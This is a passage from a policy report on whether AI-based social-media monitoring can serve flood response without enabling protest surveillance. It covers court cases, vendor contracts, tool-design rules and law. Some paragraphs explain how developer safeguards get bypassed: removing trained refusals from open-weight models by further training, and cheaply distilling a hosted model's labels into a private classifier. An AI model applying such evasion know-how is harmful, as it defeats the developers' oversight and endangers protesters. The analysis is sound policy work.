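Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In California, the district court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It found that Anthropic had no access to its models once the department deployed them, and set aside the designation made under the narrower law. The court also stressed that the department could choose any vendor.

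On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the department couldn't keep using an old one forever.

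This reasoning affects technical enforcement as well as the contract. A developer that trains its model to refuse surveillance has more control over government users than one that only writes a rule, and the majority treated such control as part of the risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memo in June had already barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on unless the government approves.

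Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same threat if it refused the department's demands.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that it would agree, since it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive. Constantin reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by September.

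A developer that refuses a city police department over protest monitoring mainly risks losing the sale, because the department can't designate a company a national security risk. Federal agencies that watch protests, such as the Department of Homeland Security, are part of a government that has shown it may punish a refusal.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which let the department use the models "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". The department may use the models for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in policing, and other laws allow it.

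These terms still allowed much protest monitoring, since posts on X aren't private and monitoring confined to one march isn't obviously unconstrained. Tech Policy Press inferred more broadly that the government considers domestic mass surveillance sometimes legal, in which case a promise to obey the law doesn't prevent it.

After protests from users and employees, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", according to the EFF, a digital rights group. On March 2, OpenAI announced stronger wording, under which the department would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including through personal information it had bought. The department confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use it.

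The ban on using bought information matters for protests because vendors like Dataminr sell posts with the authors' names attached. But the ban covers "U.S. persons", which normally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student at a march might fall outside it. It is also unclear whether a map of a crowd without names counts as monitoring persons. The new sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", a phrase the EFF objected to.

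OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance law as it stands today, so that later changes in the law wouldn't loosen the limits. The published extracts give a date for a directive on autonomous weapons, but not for the surveillance laws or the executive order on intelligence. Unless another clause fixes their versions, the department could argue that later changes to them apply.

The larger difference from Anthropic's arrangement is how much the developer can see. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps control of its safeguards and operates classifiers that it says can independently verify whether the department crosses OpenAI's limits. Staff with security clearances also take part. If this works as described, OpenAI would have a chance to notice a stream of requests about a march, a chance Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov. OpenAI has published no results from these checks,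 and it acknowledges in its principles that its view may be limited in highly sensitive settings.

Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post from inside OpenAI, argues that critics have focused too much on the contract's wording and too little on how the two sides carry it out. The Dataminr records partly support this, since a clear ban didn't stop the company's alerts. But exact wording still matters, because without it OpenAI's classifiers would have no agreed limit to enforce.

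### Models that developers can't supervise

All of these checks except the contract need the developer, or a company working with it, to run the model. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no account to suspend and no requests to review, and the user can often remove trained refusals with further training. Meta can enforce Llama's licence in court only if it learns of a breach and can reach the user. The tool that reported protests to Chinese authorities came to light because its makers also used ChatGPT.

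Adapting an open-weight model to posts about marches would probably be as cheap as Han and colleagues found it for disaster posts. A vendor can also use a hosted model just long enough to label training data for its own model, as Ativo and colleagues did when they trained a small model on GPT-4o's labels. At the price they paid, labelling 5,000 protest posts would cost about $14, and the hosted model's developer would see one batch of requests before the vendor switched to a model it ran itself. Anthropic bans training AI models on Claude's output without permission, and OpenAI now bans using its output, including labels, to train a substitute for its models unless the customer's agreement allows it. These rules are meant to protect the companies' own models, but they also put a legal obstacle in the way of a cheap protest classifier, and of a cheap flood classifier made the same way.

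Little is public about which language models monitoring vendors use. The Geofeedia and Media Sonar cases predate these models, and Dataminr's alerts to police don't identify the model that wrote them. The Llama-based tool is the clearest documented case of a protest monitor built on a known model. X's enterprise licence prohibits using posts for AI, which gives vendors a reason not to advertise an outside model. A developer that wanted to know whether police alerts ran on its service would have to search its own accounts for such alerts.

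Emergency offices have good reasons to prefer a model they can run themselves. A flood can cut their internet connection, and a hosted model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its users. Constantin reports that developers in India lost access overnight in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models. A county that runs a model on a laptop avoids both problems, but the developer then cannot tell whether staff use it to analyze posts about disasters or protests.

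## Whether a tool can be built to serve one use and not the other

AI developers often can't tell how people use their models. Whoever builds a monitoring tool around a model has more control, because the builder chooses who can log in, what appears on the screen and when the software runs. X's developer policy makes vendors responsible for designing services that prevent users from breaking X's rules, which ban monitoring protests.

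A builder could restrict a tool by customer, by the user's declared purpose or by topic, or could stop it from giving notice of planned gatherings. The builder could also leave out names, handles and faces, show only counts for an area, run the tool only during a declared disaster, or open its logs to outside auditors.

### Eight alerts in one week

Suppose a river floods a county on a Tuesday night and the governor declares a disaster at noon on Wednesday. Police and emergency managers share a monitoring tool, which could send them eight alerts that week. The table shows the result of applying six of the rules to these alerts, each on its own. "Unclear" means the result depends on how somebody words or reads the rule. The table leaves out customer limits and logs because neither depends on what an alert is about.

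| Alert | Flood purposes only | No protest topics | No planned gatherings | No names, handles or faces | Area counts only | Declared disaster only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded street, man of 81 trapped upstairs (Tuesday night) | Sent | Sent | Sent | Sent, but staff can't write back | Address lost | Withheld |
| Junction blocked, no cause given | Unclear | Unclear | Sent | Sent | Junction lost | Sent |
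| Peaceful rally in a park | Withheld | Withheld | Sent | Sent | Crowd visible | Sent |
| March planned for Saturday | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Sent | Unclear | Sent |
| Armed people at the rally | Withheld | Withheld | Sent | Sent | Lost among rally posts | Sent |
| Tear gas near a hospital | Unclear | Unclear | Sent | Sent | Unclear | Sent |
| Volunteers to fill sandbags on Saturday | Sent | Sent | Unclear | Sent | Unclear | Sent |
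| Flood victims plan a protest at the relief centre | Unclear | Withheld | Withheld | Sent | Unclear | Sent |

Most people would probably want the tool to report the flooded street, the junction, the weapons, the tear gas and the sandbags, but not the rally or the march, and no column shows that result. The protest at the relief centre is debatable, since emergency managers need to know that aid isn't arriving.

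### Who is asking, and why

Selling the tool only to fire services and emergency managers would keep it from police intelligence units, but also from police evacuating a flooded street. A small county where the sheriff runs emergency management might not get the tool. Purchase records let outsiders check who bought a licence, but not who uses the tool.

Flock Safety sells police licence-plate cameras and the software to search them. 404 Media's *Flock Taught Cops How to Surveil No Kings Protesters* describes a training webinar in which a Flock manager presented one product for both emergency response and watching parades and protests. An incident commander could follow live video as a protest moved through a park and see where it had held up traffic.

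People can also get around limits on which customers may use a tool. According to the EFF, federal immigration agencies reached Flock's data through local police who ran searches for them or lent them logins. Aid agencies in Syria have tried to prevent this kind of sharing. Their *Syrian Arab Republic Information Sharing Protocol* (2025) counts showing somebody a screen as sharing, and forbids giving information to any authorities unless all the relevant partners have agreed. A county that wanted to keep flood alerts from its police intelligence unit would need a similar rule, because an emergency manager could otherwise forward them.

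#### Declared purposes

The best public test of requiring police to state a purpose comes from Flock's cameras, which record number plates rather than social media posts. Officers had to type a reason for each search, and the EFF obtained logs of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of searches connected with protests, often giving the reason as just "protest". Some of these searches were meant to protect protesters, including 22 that police in Wichita, Kansas, ran after a tip about somebody causing harm at protests.

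The reason box didn't stop any of this, but it gave outsiders evidence. Flock then added filters, which Flock Safety's *Search Safeguards* describes as excluding a camera network when the stated reason involves immigration enforcement or reproductive care. The ACLU of San Diego's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* reports that officers got past a filter introduced in June 2025 by typing "investigation", or even "hehehe". A filter on the word "protest" would presumably fail in the same way. Outsiders would also lose this evidence, because officers who used to write "protest" would write something else. About 20 percent of the searches the EFF reviewed already had vague reasons.

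In December 2025 Flock also began requiring officers to choose an offence from a list (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). In August 2026 it said that officers would have to enter a code tying each search to a case, and that it would flag emergency overrides for review (Fortune, 2026). A case code is harder to invent than a reason, because it has to match a record in another system.

A disaster tool could ask users for the dispatch number of an emergency call. In the first minutes of an earthquake there isn't one, so disaster staff would constantly override the requirement, and reviewers would have trouble spotting the few misuses.

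#### Access checks for AI models

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes similar checks for AI models, because users can make up any context they type. The developer sorts sensitive outputs into categories and decides what proof each one requires, from an identity check to a professional certificate. When the model starts to produce an answer in one of these categories, the system checks whether the user has supplied that proof. If not, it refuses, or answers and records the request for review.

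Wybitul estimated from usage data that only 0.85 percent of queries would face a check even if every question about pathogens required one, and that an identity check would cost under $2 per user. Nobody had tried the proposal, and the estimates depend on few people asking for the sensitive knowledge. But nearly every request to a flood tool is for a place and a time, so a check on that output would apply to almost all requests.

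A credential also shows who a user is, but not what they are using the tool for. A police lieutenant fully qualified to run an evacuation could use the same tool to monitor a protest march. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests also checking over time that a user's queries match the purpose they declared, which would help here.

Wybitul warns that tying identities to requests creates a surveillance risk of its own. If a rights group used such a service to count protests, the developer would hold a list of every protest the group had asked about.

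### Topic and timing

A ban on protest topics blocks alerts about rallies and marches, but it also blocks reports of armed people, the protest alerts that emergency staff most need. It would also stop some protective work. *Social and digital media monitoring for nonviolence* (Canevez, Winter and Bock, 2023) describes peace organisations that try to help nonviolent activists. Their monitors follow social media during demonstrations and alert local violence-prevention workers when trouble seems likely.

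The ban also has to work on every post. The Arabic unrest filter described earlier found 87 percent of relevant posts. If a vendor used a filter that good to block protest posts, and ten people each posted about the same march, at least one post would get through about three times in four, assuming the filter's errors were independent. One post is enough to reveal the time and place. Blocking works better after the tool has grouped posts into events, because a single decision then covers everything about the march.

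Withholding notice of planned gatherings hinders disaster work much less, because floods are not planned events. It would mainly block calls for volunteers, such as the sandbag team, and a builder could exempt those by applying the rule only to protests. Emergency managers also have to prepare for large crowds, but they can get the dates from permit applications. Police can too, as the force in Washington did, so the rule would matter mostly for marches without a permit and for officers who would never have heard of a protest without an alert.

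The timing rule needs a cut-off. Dataminr's notice of the 2022 rally in Washington went out 13 minutes ahead, and a post that says "everyone to City Hall now" gives no future date. An outside auditor could check whether the tool follows both rules, without seeing any customer's account, by running invented posts through it and reading the alerts it produces.

### Names, places and counts

Crisis mappers were leaving names off public maps years before police alerts became controversial. The Standby Task Force, a volunteer group, mapped the conflict in Libya in 2011 for OCHA, the UN office that coordinates humanitarian aid. The two organizations' *Security Concerns for Libya Crisis Map* (2011) describes how they limited what the map revealed.

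The public map of reports from Libya showed only a title and a location for each report, and volunteers removed names from the titles. A second, password-protected map held the full text and the link to the source, for volunteers and staff whom OCHA had approved. New volunteers first had to answer questions about their background, in case people working for the Libyan government tried to join. Aid operations were mapped at the centre of a town rather than at their real address, unless the location had already appeared in the press or on Twitter.

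According to the Standby Task Force's *Libya Crisis Map Deployment Report*, the OCHA staff who worked on the map reaffirmed its value, while others at the UN said that nobody had yet demonstrated a use for live maps. The Task Force was reviewing its own work, so the praise deserves some caution.

Leaving out names and handles keeps a tool from producing a list of people at a march, but it also keeps disaster staff from writing back to someone who forgot to give an address, or looking at an account's earlier posts to judge whether a report is credible. A tool could copy the Libya arrangement and reveal an account only when a staff member opens a call for help, with a record of who opened it.

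The builder would also have to reword posts, because anyone can paste a quoted sentence into a search engine and find its author. But X forbids storing location data except as part of a post, so a map pin without the post might break a rule that X wrote to protect privacy.

Disasters also make any rule about names harder to keep. *On anonymity in disasters*, a paper on emergency management, notes that people often regard disasters as exceptions in which it is ethical to break rules, and that EU data protection law recognises such exceptions. Yet people in disasters also publish things they would normally keep private, such as a home address or a relative's illness, because they need help. Those posts stay up after the rescue. A short retention period would help, and it would keep an agency from searching old flood posts to learn about somebody who later joined a protest. Flock is cutting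 its standard retention from 30 days to seven.

#### Why counts can still do harm

Showing only the total number of posts in each area suits protest monitoring better than rescue, although it seems the safest design. A rally stands out on the map because it produces many posts, while a call for help from someone trapped upstairs is counted as one post among hundreds. Hiding areas with fewer than ten posts, a common way to protect individuals in published statistics, makes this worse because it removes a lone call for help from the map but still shows the rally.

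Counts of posts help emergency managers judge how large a disaster is, which the survey by Purohit and colleagues found they value highly. But the counts measure who posts, not who the disaster affects. *Critical Questions for Research into the Uses of Social Media in Crisis* (Bruns, 2013) summarises a talk in which the researcher Megan Finn pointed out that social media doesn't represent all groups in society equally.

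*Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter of the Red Cross's handbook on data protection, warns that data without names can be dangerous. In its example, an aid organisation publishes an aerial image and the number of people fleeing an attack. Neither identifies anyone, but an armed group uses them to find the people and take reprisals. A heat map of a march could guide police in the same way.

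The Syria protocol deals with this by classifying information by level of detail. The number of attacks on health facilities in each community is public, while the locations of airstrikes and the coordinates of hospitals are strictly confidential, and one organisation can disclose them to another only after a formal request. Outsiders can easily check whether this kind of rule is being followed, since anyone can see how precise a published map is.

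*Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), guidance from the IASC, a committee of UN agencies and other aid organisations, applies the same idea across the sector. Under the guidance, organisations should define a purpose, manage only the data that purpose requires, and keep sensitive data no longer than necessary. The guidance classes information that identifies a group, for instance by religion or location, as potentially sensitive.

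The principles are not a compliance standard, and the guidance describes practice as often inconsistent. But the Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Revised OCHA Data Responsibility Guidelines* calls its rules a minimum standard across OCHA, and they also cover data that other aid groups manage in activities OCHA coordinates. Police departments and alert vendors could adopt any of this, but the guidance does not require them to.

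### Only during a declared disaster

A tool that runs only after an official declaration can't monitor protests during the rest of the year. Outsiders can verify this rule more easily than the others because declarations are public and dated. But in the table, the rule blocks the report of the flooded street, which came in on Tuesday night, and allows every protest alert from Wednesday on. Small floods and fires may never lead to a declaration. Governors also declare emergencies over unrest, as Maryland's did in Baltimore in April 2015, so the rule would have to list the hazards that count.

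Someone other than a governor could decide when to activate the tool. The Standby Task Force's *Activation Criteria* asked an organisation that wanted help to name a contact person and specify the tasks. Deployments normally lasted no more than two weeks, and an organisation that wanted longer met with the group on day ten to discuss it. These conditions covered who was asking for help, what they needed and for how long, though the group could relax them.

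Vetting could be quick. When a typhoon hit the Philippines in December 2012, the volunteer network that included the Standby Task Force reviewed the UN's request within an hour, according to the Task Force's *How the UN Used Social Media in Response to Typhoon Pablo (Updated)*. The volunteers then analysed over 20,000 tweets. The Department of Homeland Security had taken nine days to authorise its monitoring after the Haiti earthquake.

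The Standby Task Force found pictures and videos of the typhoon with Geofeedia, which police later used on protests. The group's *Mapsters Partner with Geofeedia to Improve Media Monitoring Efforts* says that the company provided the software free in return for expert feedback. The volunteers' own procedures set the limits on what they used it for and for how long, and Geofeedia could sell the same software to customers with no such limits.

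Finn raised a deeper problem with switching a tool on and off. The usual definition treats a disaster as an event with clear limits in time and place, but a flood may be over for the weather service within days while the people it displaced are still looking for housing months later. If they protest about that, the protest is part of the disaster, and a manager who asks to keep the tool on might sincerely want to help them.

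### Logs that outsiders can check

Without a log, nobody outside the vendor can tell whether the other rules work in daily use, though a log doesn't block anything itself. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that litigates over licence-plate cameras, has identified well over 100 cases of misuse, including one in which a police chief in Georgia tracked an ex-girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times. It argues that nobody can check whether the reasons given for searches are true, because there are too many searches and the reasons are too vague.

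Alerts should be easier to audit than searches, because an auditor can read what the tool sent without having to trust an officer's explanation. The auditor needs only a small sample. The Washington police received 160,000 emails from Dataminr in about two years. If 1 percent of them had announced planned protests, a random sample of 300, which takes about a day to read, would have had a 95 percent chance of including at least one of those.

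The auditor has to get the log directly from the vendor. Flock Safety tells police agencies in its *Policy Pulse* that they can remove the search reason, the case number or both from the records they export for public oversight. If every agency had removed the search reason earlier, the EFF could not have found the searches marked "protest". X requires vendors to delete posts that users have deleted, so the log should probably keep the alert's wording, time and recipient, but not the post.

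### Combining the rules

A vendor could combine the rules that hinder disaster work least. The tool would withhold posts about protests, whether planned or under way, unless they reported one of a short list of hazards, such as weapons, gas, fire or injuries. It would hide the accounts behind posts, except for calls for help, and an auditor would check a sample of the log. The list of hazards would have to leave out blocked roads, or the tool would show posts about almost every march. It would report road closures separately, without giving the cause.

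The tool would then send five of the eight alerts: those about the flooded street, the junction, the weapons, the tear gas and the sandbags. It would withhold the alerts about the rally, the march and the protest at the relief centre, though it could still report that aid hadn't arrived. These rules would not restrain an agency that built its own tool from an open-weight model or found a vendor without them.

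Three of the alerts sent would remain disputable. A report of a gun at a rally might be a joke or a rumour, and in many US states people may legally carry guns there. Tear gas usually means that police are already on the scene, so the alert mainly helps the hospital, but it also shows every other agency where the protesters are. The junction closure is the hardest case. One closure reveals little, but a new one reported every five minutes, each a block further on, would show the route of the march without any mention of a protest. The vendor could delay the alerts or make the locations less exact, but an ambulance driver needs to know which junction is closed now.

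## Law, public safety and the effect on people who protest

A police department that builds its own monitoring tool avoids the contracts of platforms, vendors and AI developers, but it is still subject to the law. No US federal statute specifically covers police reading public posts about protests. Several older rules cover parts of the practice, but most of them concern records about particular people or groups, so they usually do not apply to a map of a crowd without names.

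### What binds agencies in the United States

The First Amendment stops the government from punishing people for lawful speech and assembly, but it is much less clear whether it stops the government from watching them. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) concerned an Army programme that collected information on political meetings and protests. The Army had expanded the programme after sending troops to the 1967 Detroit riots, and defended it as preparation for the next emergency. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that people couldn't sue merely because the programme made them afraid to speak. They had to show a specific harm or the threat of one.

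The Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, offers little protection for public posts. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search when they make Google hand over location data for phones near a crime scene. The ruling should help people who carried a phone to a march, but it probably doesn't protect their public posts about it.

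The Privacy Act of 1974 bars federal agencies from keeping records of how a person exercises First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it or the record belongs to an authorised law enforcement activity. Courts disagree about how long the law enforcement exception lasts. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), a federal appeals court in California made the FBI delete a 2004 memo about the website Antiwar.com because the memo no longer served an authorised law enforcement purpose. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has asked only whether a record was relevant when the agency collected it. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it doesn't bind city police.

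Another federal rule, 28 CFR Part 23, does apply to local police. It governs shared criminal intelligence databases supported by certain federal grants, including many fusion center systems. An agency may add a person or group only on reasonable suspicion of involvement in crime, and may not record political views or associations unless they relate directly to that crime. Adding someone to the database for organising a march would normally break this rule. An emailed alert naming the organiser might not break it if the alert never enters the database.

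According to the National Policing Institute's *A Study of Bias in the Washington D.C. Metropolitan Police Department* (2022), a review for the city's police complaints office, Washington's police may not investigate First Amendment activity unless there is a crime or the threat of one. But officers can search public posts for a legitimate law enforcement purpose without a supervisor's permission, and police staff told the reviewers that such posts were their most common source of information about upcoming events. In practice, the department treats finding out about a protest as different from investigating it.

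Some cities regulate the purchase of surveillance tools. Freedom House's *How Domestic Spying Tools Undermine Racial Justice Protests* cites community-control rules in Oakland and San Francisco, and a New York law that requires police to disclose their surveillance tools. Community-control rules generally require a department to get the elected council's approval and have a written use policy before it acquires surveillance technology. They usually let police use an unapproved tool in an emergency and report it afterwards. This exception is useful in a flood, but it could also apply during unrest.

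#### Memphis

The most detailed US ruling on police reading activists' posts comes from Memphis. In 1978 the city settled a lawsuit by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. The decree banned "political intelligence", which covered gathering, filing or passing on information about people's beliefs, associations or other uses of their First Amendment rights.

Four activists sued under the decree in 2017, after the public learned that activists were on a list of people who needed a police escort inside City Hall. Judge Jon McCalla dismissed the four because they weren't parties to the decree, but let the ACLU of Tennessee continue. The evidence included a fake Facebook account that police had used to befriend activists. According to Freedom House, police recorded the names of 58 people who had liked a non-public post recommending a book by the organiser Saul Alinsky.

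McCalla ruled in October 2018 that the city had violated the decree. The police department's Office of Homeland Security, originally created to prevent terrorism, had shifted its focus to people who staged protests. Some officers apparently thought they were complying because they had no partisan motive, but the ruling made clear that a violation doesn't require one, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. The court, as quoted by the ACLU, attributed the violations to a "shared misunderstanding of the Decree's requirements" that resulted from the city's failure to train its officers.

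According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court in *Blanchard v. City of Memphis* ordered the city to write new guidelines, train officers and produce a manual for social media searches. Every three months, the city had to give the court a list of all the terms officers had searched for. The court also appointed an independent monitor, Edward Stanton, a former federal prosecutor whom the city had proposed.

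The list of search terms is a better check than the reason box on Flock's cameras, because it records what officers searched for. A search for the name of a march would show up even if the officer gave traffic planning as the reason. But a service like First Alert sends alerts on topics chosen in advance, so officers could follow marches without typing any search terms. To get the same check on such a service, a court would have to ask for its settings and the alerts it sent.

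The city argued that new technology had made the decree obsolete and asked the court to end it, then to modify it. After a hearing in June 2020, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee issued its *Modified Decree* (2020), which, according to the ACLU, expanded the old language to cover social media and electronic surveillance. The decree binds the city but not the federal government. According to the Office of Rep. Maxwell Frost's *Right to Record Act of 2026* (2026), the ACLU is suing the Memphis Safe Task Force, a federally led operation, alleging that it targeted people for recording police.

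### Getting a case into court

*Laird* still makes it hard to challenge monitoring itself. Three labor unions nonetheless sued the State Department and Homeland Security in October 2025 over a programme that, they allege, uses AI to scan the posts of noncitizens lawfully in the country and threatens their immigration status over views the government dislikes. The U.S. government (2026) replied that the unions lacked standing, meaning they had no injury that entitled them to sue, and that the order they wanted would interfere with immigration law.

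On October 1, 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss the unions' case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. EFF's *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward* (2026), by one of the unions' lawyers, calls the ruling their first major win. The judge decided that the unions could sue, but did not decide whether the programme was unlawful. The unions also had a stronger complaint than the people in *Laird*, because losing a visa is a specific harm.

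In June 2025 a federal appeals court threw out a challenge to a rule that makes visa applicants disclose their social media accounts. Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025) reports that the two film organisations that sued hadn't shown that winning would remedy their injury.

People who sue over surveillance can also struggle to prove that a record of them exists. In Maine, people who had watched and filmed immigration agents sued Homeland Security in February 2026. One says an agent told her she would end up on a "domestic terrorist watchlist". The department denies keeping any such database, and its lawyer told the court that agents had acted inappropriately in saying it did. The judge refused an emergency order in March because there was too little evidence at that stage, according to Bloomberg Law's *Maine Protestors Lose Bid for Order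 Limiting ICE Data Collection* (2026). *Defending Maine communities from federal surveillance and intimidation* (2026), by Protect Democracy, which represents the observers, lists a new request for an injunction in October but no ruling on it.

### Bills before Congress in 2026

Members of both parties have introduced bills on surveillance this year, mostly in response to immigration enforcement. None has become law. The table lists their main terms and how each would probably affect a march alert based on public posts.

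| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on an alert about a march |
|---|---|---|
| ICE Out of Our Faces Act (February) | Ban facial recognition by two immigration agencies, delete the data and let people sue | None, unless the alert uses faces |
| Stop ICE Intimidation Act | Make the immigration agency certify that it doesn't target lawful bystanders, as a condition of funding | Probably none |
| Surveillance Accountability Act (April) | Require a warrant for searches that significantly impinge on privacy, and let people sue | Probably none, as the posts are public |
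| H.R. 7901 | Stop federal police from buying personal data from brokers | Unclear if the alert names people |
| Right to Record Act (June) | Let people sue federal officers who obstruct recording, or who use surveillance to intimidate | Only if an officer meant to intimidate |
| H.R. 9716 (July) | Stop federal agencies from using state or local surveillance data to get around warrants | None where no warrant is needed |

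*Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Rep. Pramila Jayapal, 2026) says state attorneys general could also seek penalties under that bill. The Surveillance Accountability Act has Republican sponsors, Thomas Massie and Lauren Boebert. *Representatives Massie, Boebert Introduce Surveillance Accountability Act* (Office of Rep. Lauren Boebert, 2026) says it would bind local as well as federal agencies, which matters because city police do much of the protest monitoring on record. The act's warrant rule depends on what counts as a significant intrusion, though, and a court might well decide that reading a public post isn't one.

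In February, Democratic leaders in Congress made demands that included a ban on the immigration agency keeping databases of individuals who take part in First Amendment activities, according to *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use*.

The proposal that best fits AI and public posts comes from a paper rather than a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) proposes that Congress bar any police force that receives federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' posts. Because the ban would be tied to grants, it would cover most local departments. But software needs only a march's time and place to find it, so a vendor could drop the sentiment scores and keep sending the same alerts.

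### Europe

European data protection law covers personal data even after people have made it public. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies and most public bodies, while a separate directive covers police. Both give political opinions extra protection. Police may process data revealing them only where strictly necessary, with safeguards, and under a legal authorisation or another listed condition. One of those conditions is that the person has plainly made the information public, which helps police who read an organiser's posts, but the processing must still be strictly necessary.

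The GDPR allows organisations to use personal data to protect somebody's vital interests, and its preamble gives natural and man-made disasters as an example. A rescue team can rely on this provision to record the address of someone trapped upstairs, but an office monitoring a peaceful march can't.

In March 2020 the Dutch army set up a centre to analyse the pandemic and its effects on society. The centre also gathered information on groups that opposed the lockdown. The newspaper NRC revealed this in November, and the defence minister then stopped the data collection. The practice was unlawful under data protection law, and later official reviews found no adequate legal basis for it.

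The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, has ruled on protest records. In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), police had logged an elderly peace campaigner's attendance at demonstrations in a database on extremism. The court accepted that police had reason to collect the information, but held that keeping it violated his right to privacy. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), Moscow police found pictures of a lone protester on a public Telegram channel, apparently used facial recognition to identify and locate him, and arrested him in the metro. The court found violations of his rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

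The EU's AI Act adds bans that have applied since February 2025. It prohibits using AI to infer political opinions from people's biometric data or to build facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. Police may not use AI to predict from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent attack. These bans do not cover software that uses social media posts to locate a march.

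The EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI that sets priorities for sending out emergency services, so software that ranks calls for help during a flood would probably need documentation, testing and human oversight. A protest map that doesn't identify anyone probably isn't on the list, so it may face fewer requirements under these rules than the flood software. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them.

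### Why police want to know

The strongest argument for monitoring protests is that people can get hurt at them, and police have to decide hours ahead how many officers to send and where. In Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, a man drove into people protesting against a white nationalist rally and killed Heather Heyer. Police who know that two hostile groups plan to meet in the same square can keep them apart. Traffic is a more ordinary reason, because a march can cut off a hospital or trap an ambulance.

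Permits don't reliably tell police what to expect. Police leaders in Washington told the National Policing Institute that some very active groups deliberately avoid giving notice, which makes planning harder and can disrupt other city services. Organisers who do apply sometimes exaggerate the expected turnout. If police know that a crowd will be peaceful, they may send fewer officers, which protesters would probably welcome.

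Crowds can be dangerous even when nobody is violent. In October 2022, 159 people died in a crush in Seoul's Itaewon district during Halloween celebrations. Crowd-density alerts could save lives at a march too, without identifying anyone.

#### January 6

The attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 is the hardest case for people who oppose all monitoring, because participants had discussed violence openly on social media. In *Examining the U.S. Capitol Attack* (2021), two Senate committees found that the Capitol Police's intelligence division knew of posts calling for violence at the Capitol, including a plan to breach it. The division didn't pass on everything it knew, and its daily reports for that week rated the likelihood of civil disturbance from "remote" to "improbable".

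*Capitol Attack* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that all ten federal agencies it reviewed had identified potential threats before the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol, but some didn't fully process or share the information. *Planned in Plain Sight* (2023), a report by a Senate committee's majority staff, found that the FBI had changed its social media monitoring contractor days before the attack, which hampered its search for threats.

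Homeland Security's inspector general reported in March 2022 that the department's intelligence office had found specific threats but issued no intelligence product about them until two days after the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. Staff who searched social media said they had hesitated to report threats after criticism of the office's work on the Portland protests in the summer of 2020. This is probably the best argument against vague restrictions, because staff who have been blamed for reporting too much and don't know where the limit is may withhold a real threat.

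These findings support reading posts for threats of violence, but they give little support for collecting more posts, because the agencies already had the warnings and failed to assess or share them. Similarly, people in Seoul had phoned the police 11 times about the crowding before the crush. Dataminr's stated rule against alerts on planned protests exempted threats, so it would still have allowed alerts on the most serious January 6 posts.

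#### How good are threat assessments?

The National Policing Institute used ACLED's data to count 36,411 peaceful protests and 1,033 riots in the United States between January 2020 and March 2022. Riots were less than 3 percent of the total, so predicting that every event would be peaceful would have been right 97 percent of the time. If a police unit had warned of 80 percent of the riots and wrongly warned of 10 percent of the peaceful protests, it would have issued about 4,470 warnings, and fewer than one in five would have been right.

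Nobody knows how accurate real police units' threat assessments are. The institute examined those written by Washington's police from January 2017 onwards and found no sign of bias, but its evidence was limited. The department had no detailed system for tracking how many demonstrations took place, and the review covered 22 large ones and relied on the department's own manuals and staff interviews. Without a list of every protest and every warning, outsiders can't count the false alarms or compare how police treated different movements.

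The public cases don't inspire much confidence in these warnings. The Capitol Police underestimated a real attack. Bulletins from the FBI (in 2015), the Postal Service and Philadelphia all raised the possibility of violence without specific information. These cases are a biased sample, since reporters look for failures and successful warnings often stay secret. Still, a department that wants its warnings trusted could publish them a year later, along with what happened.

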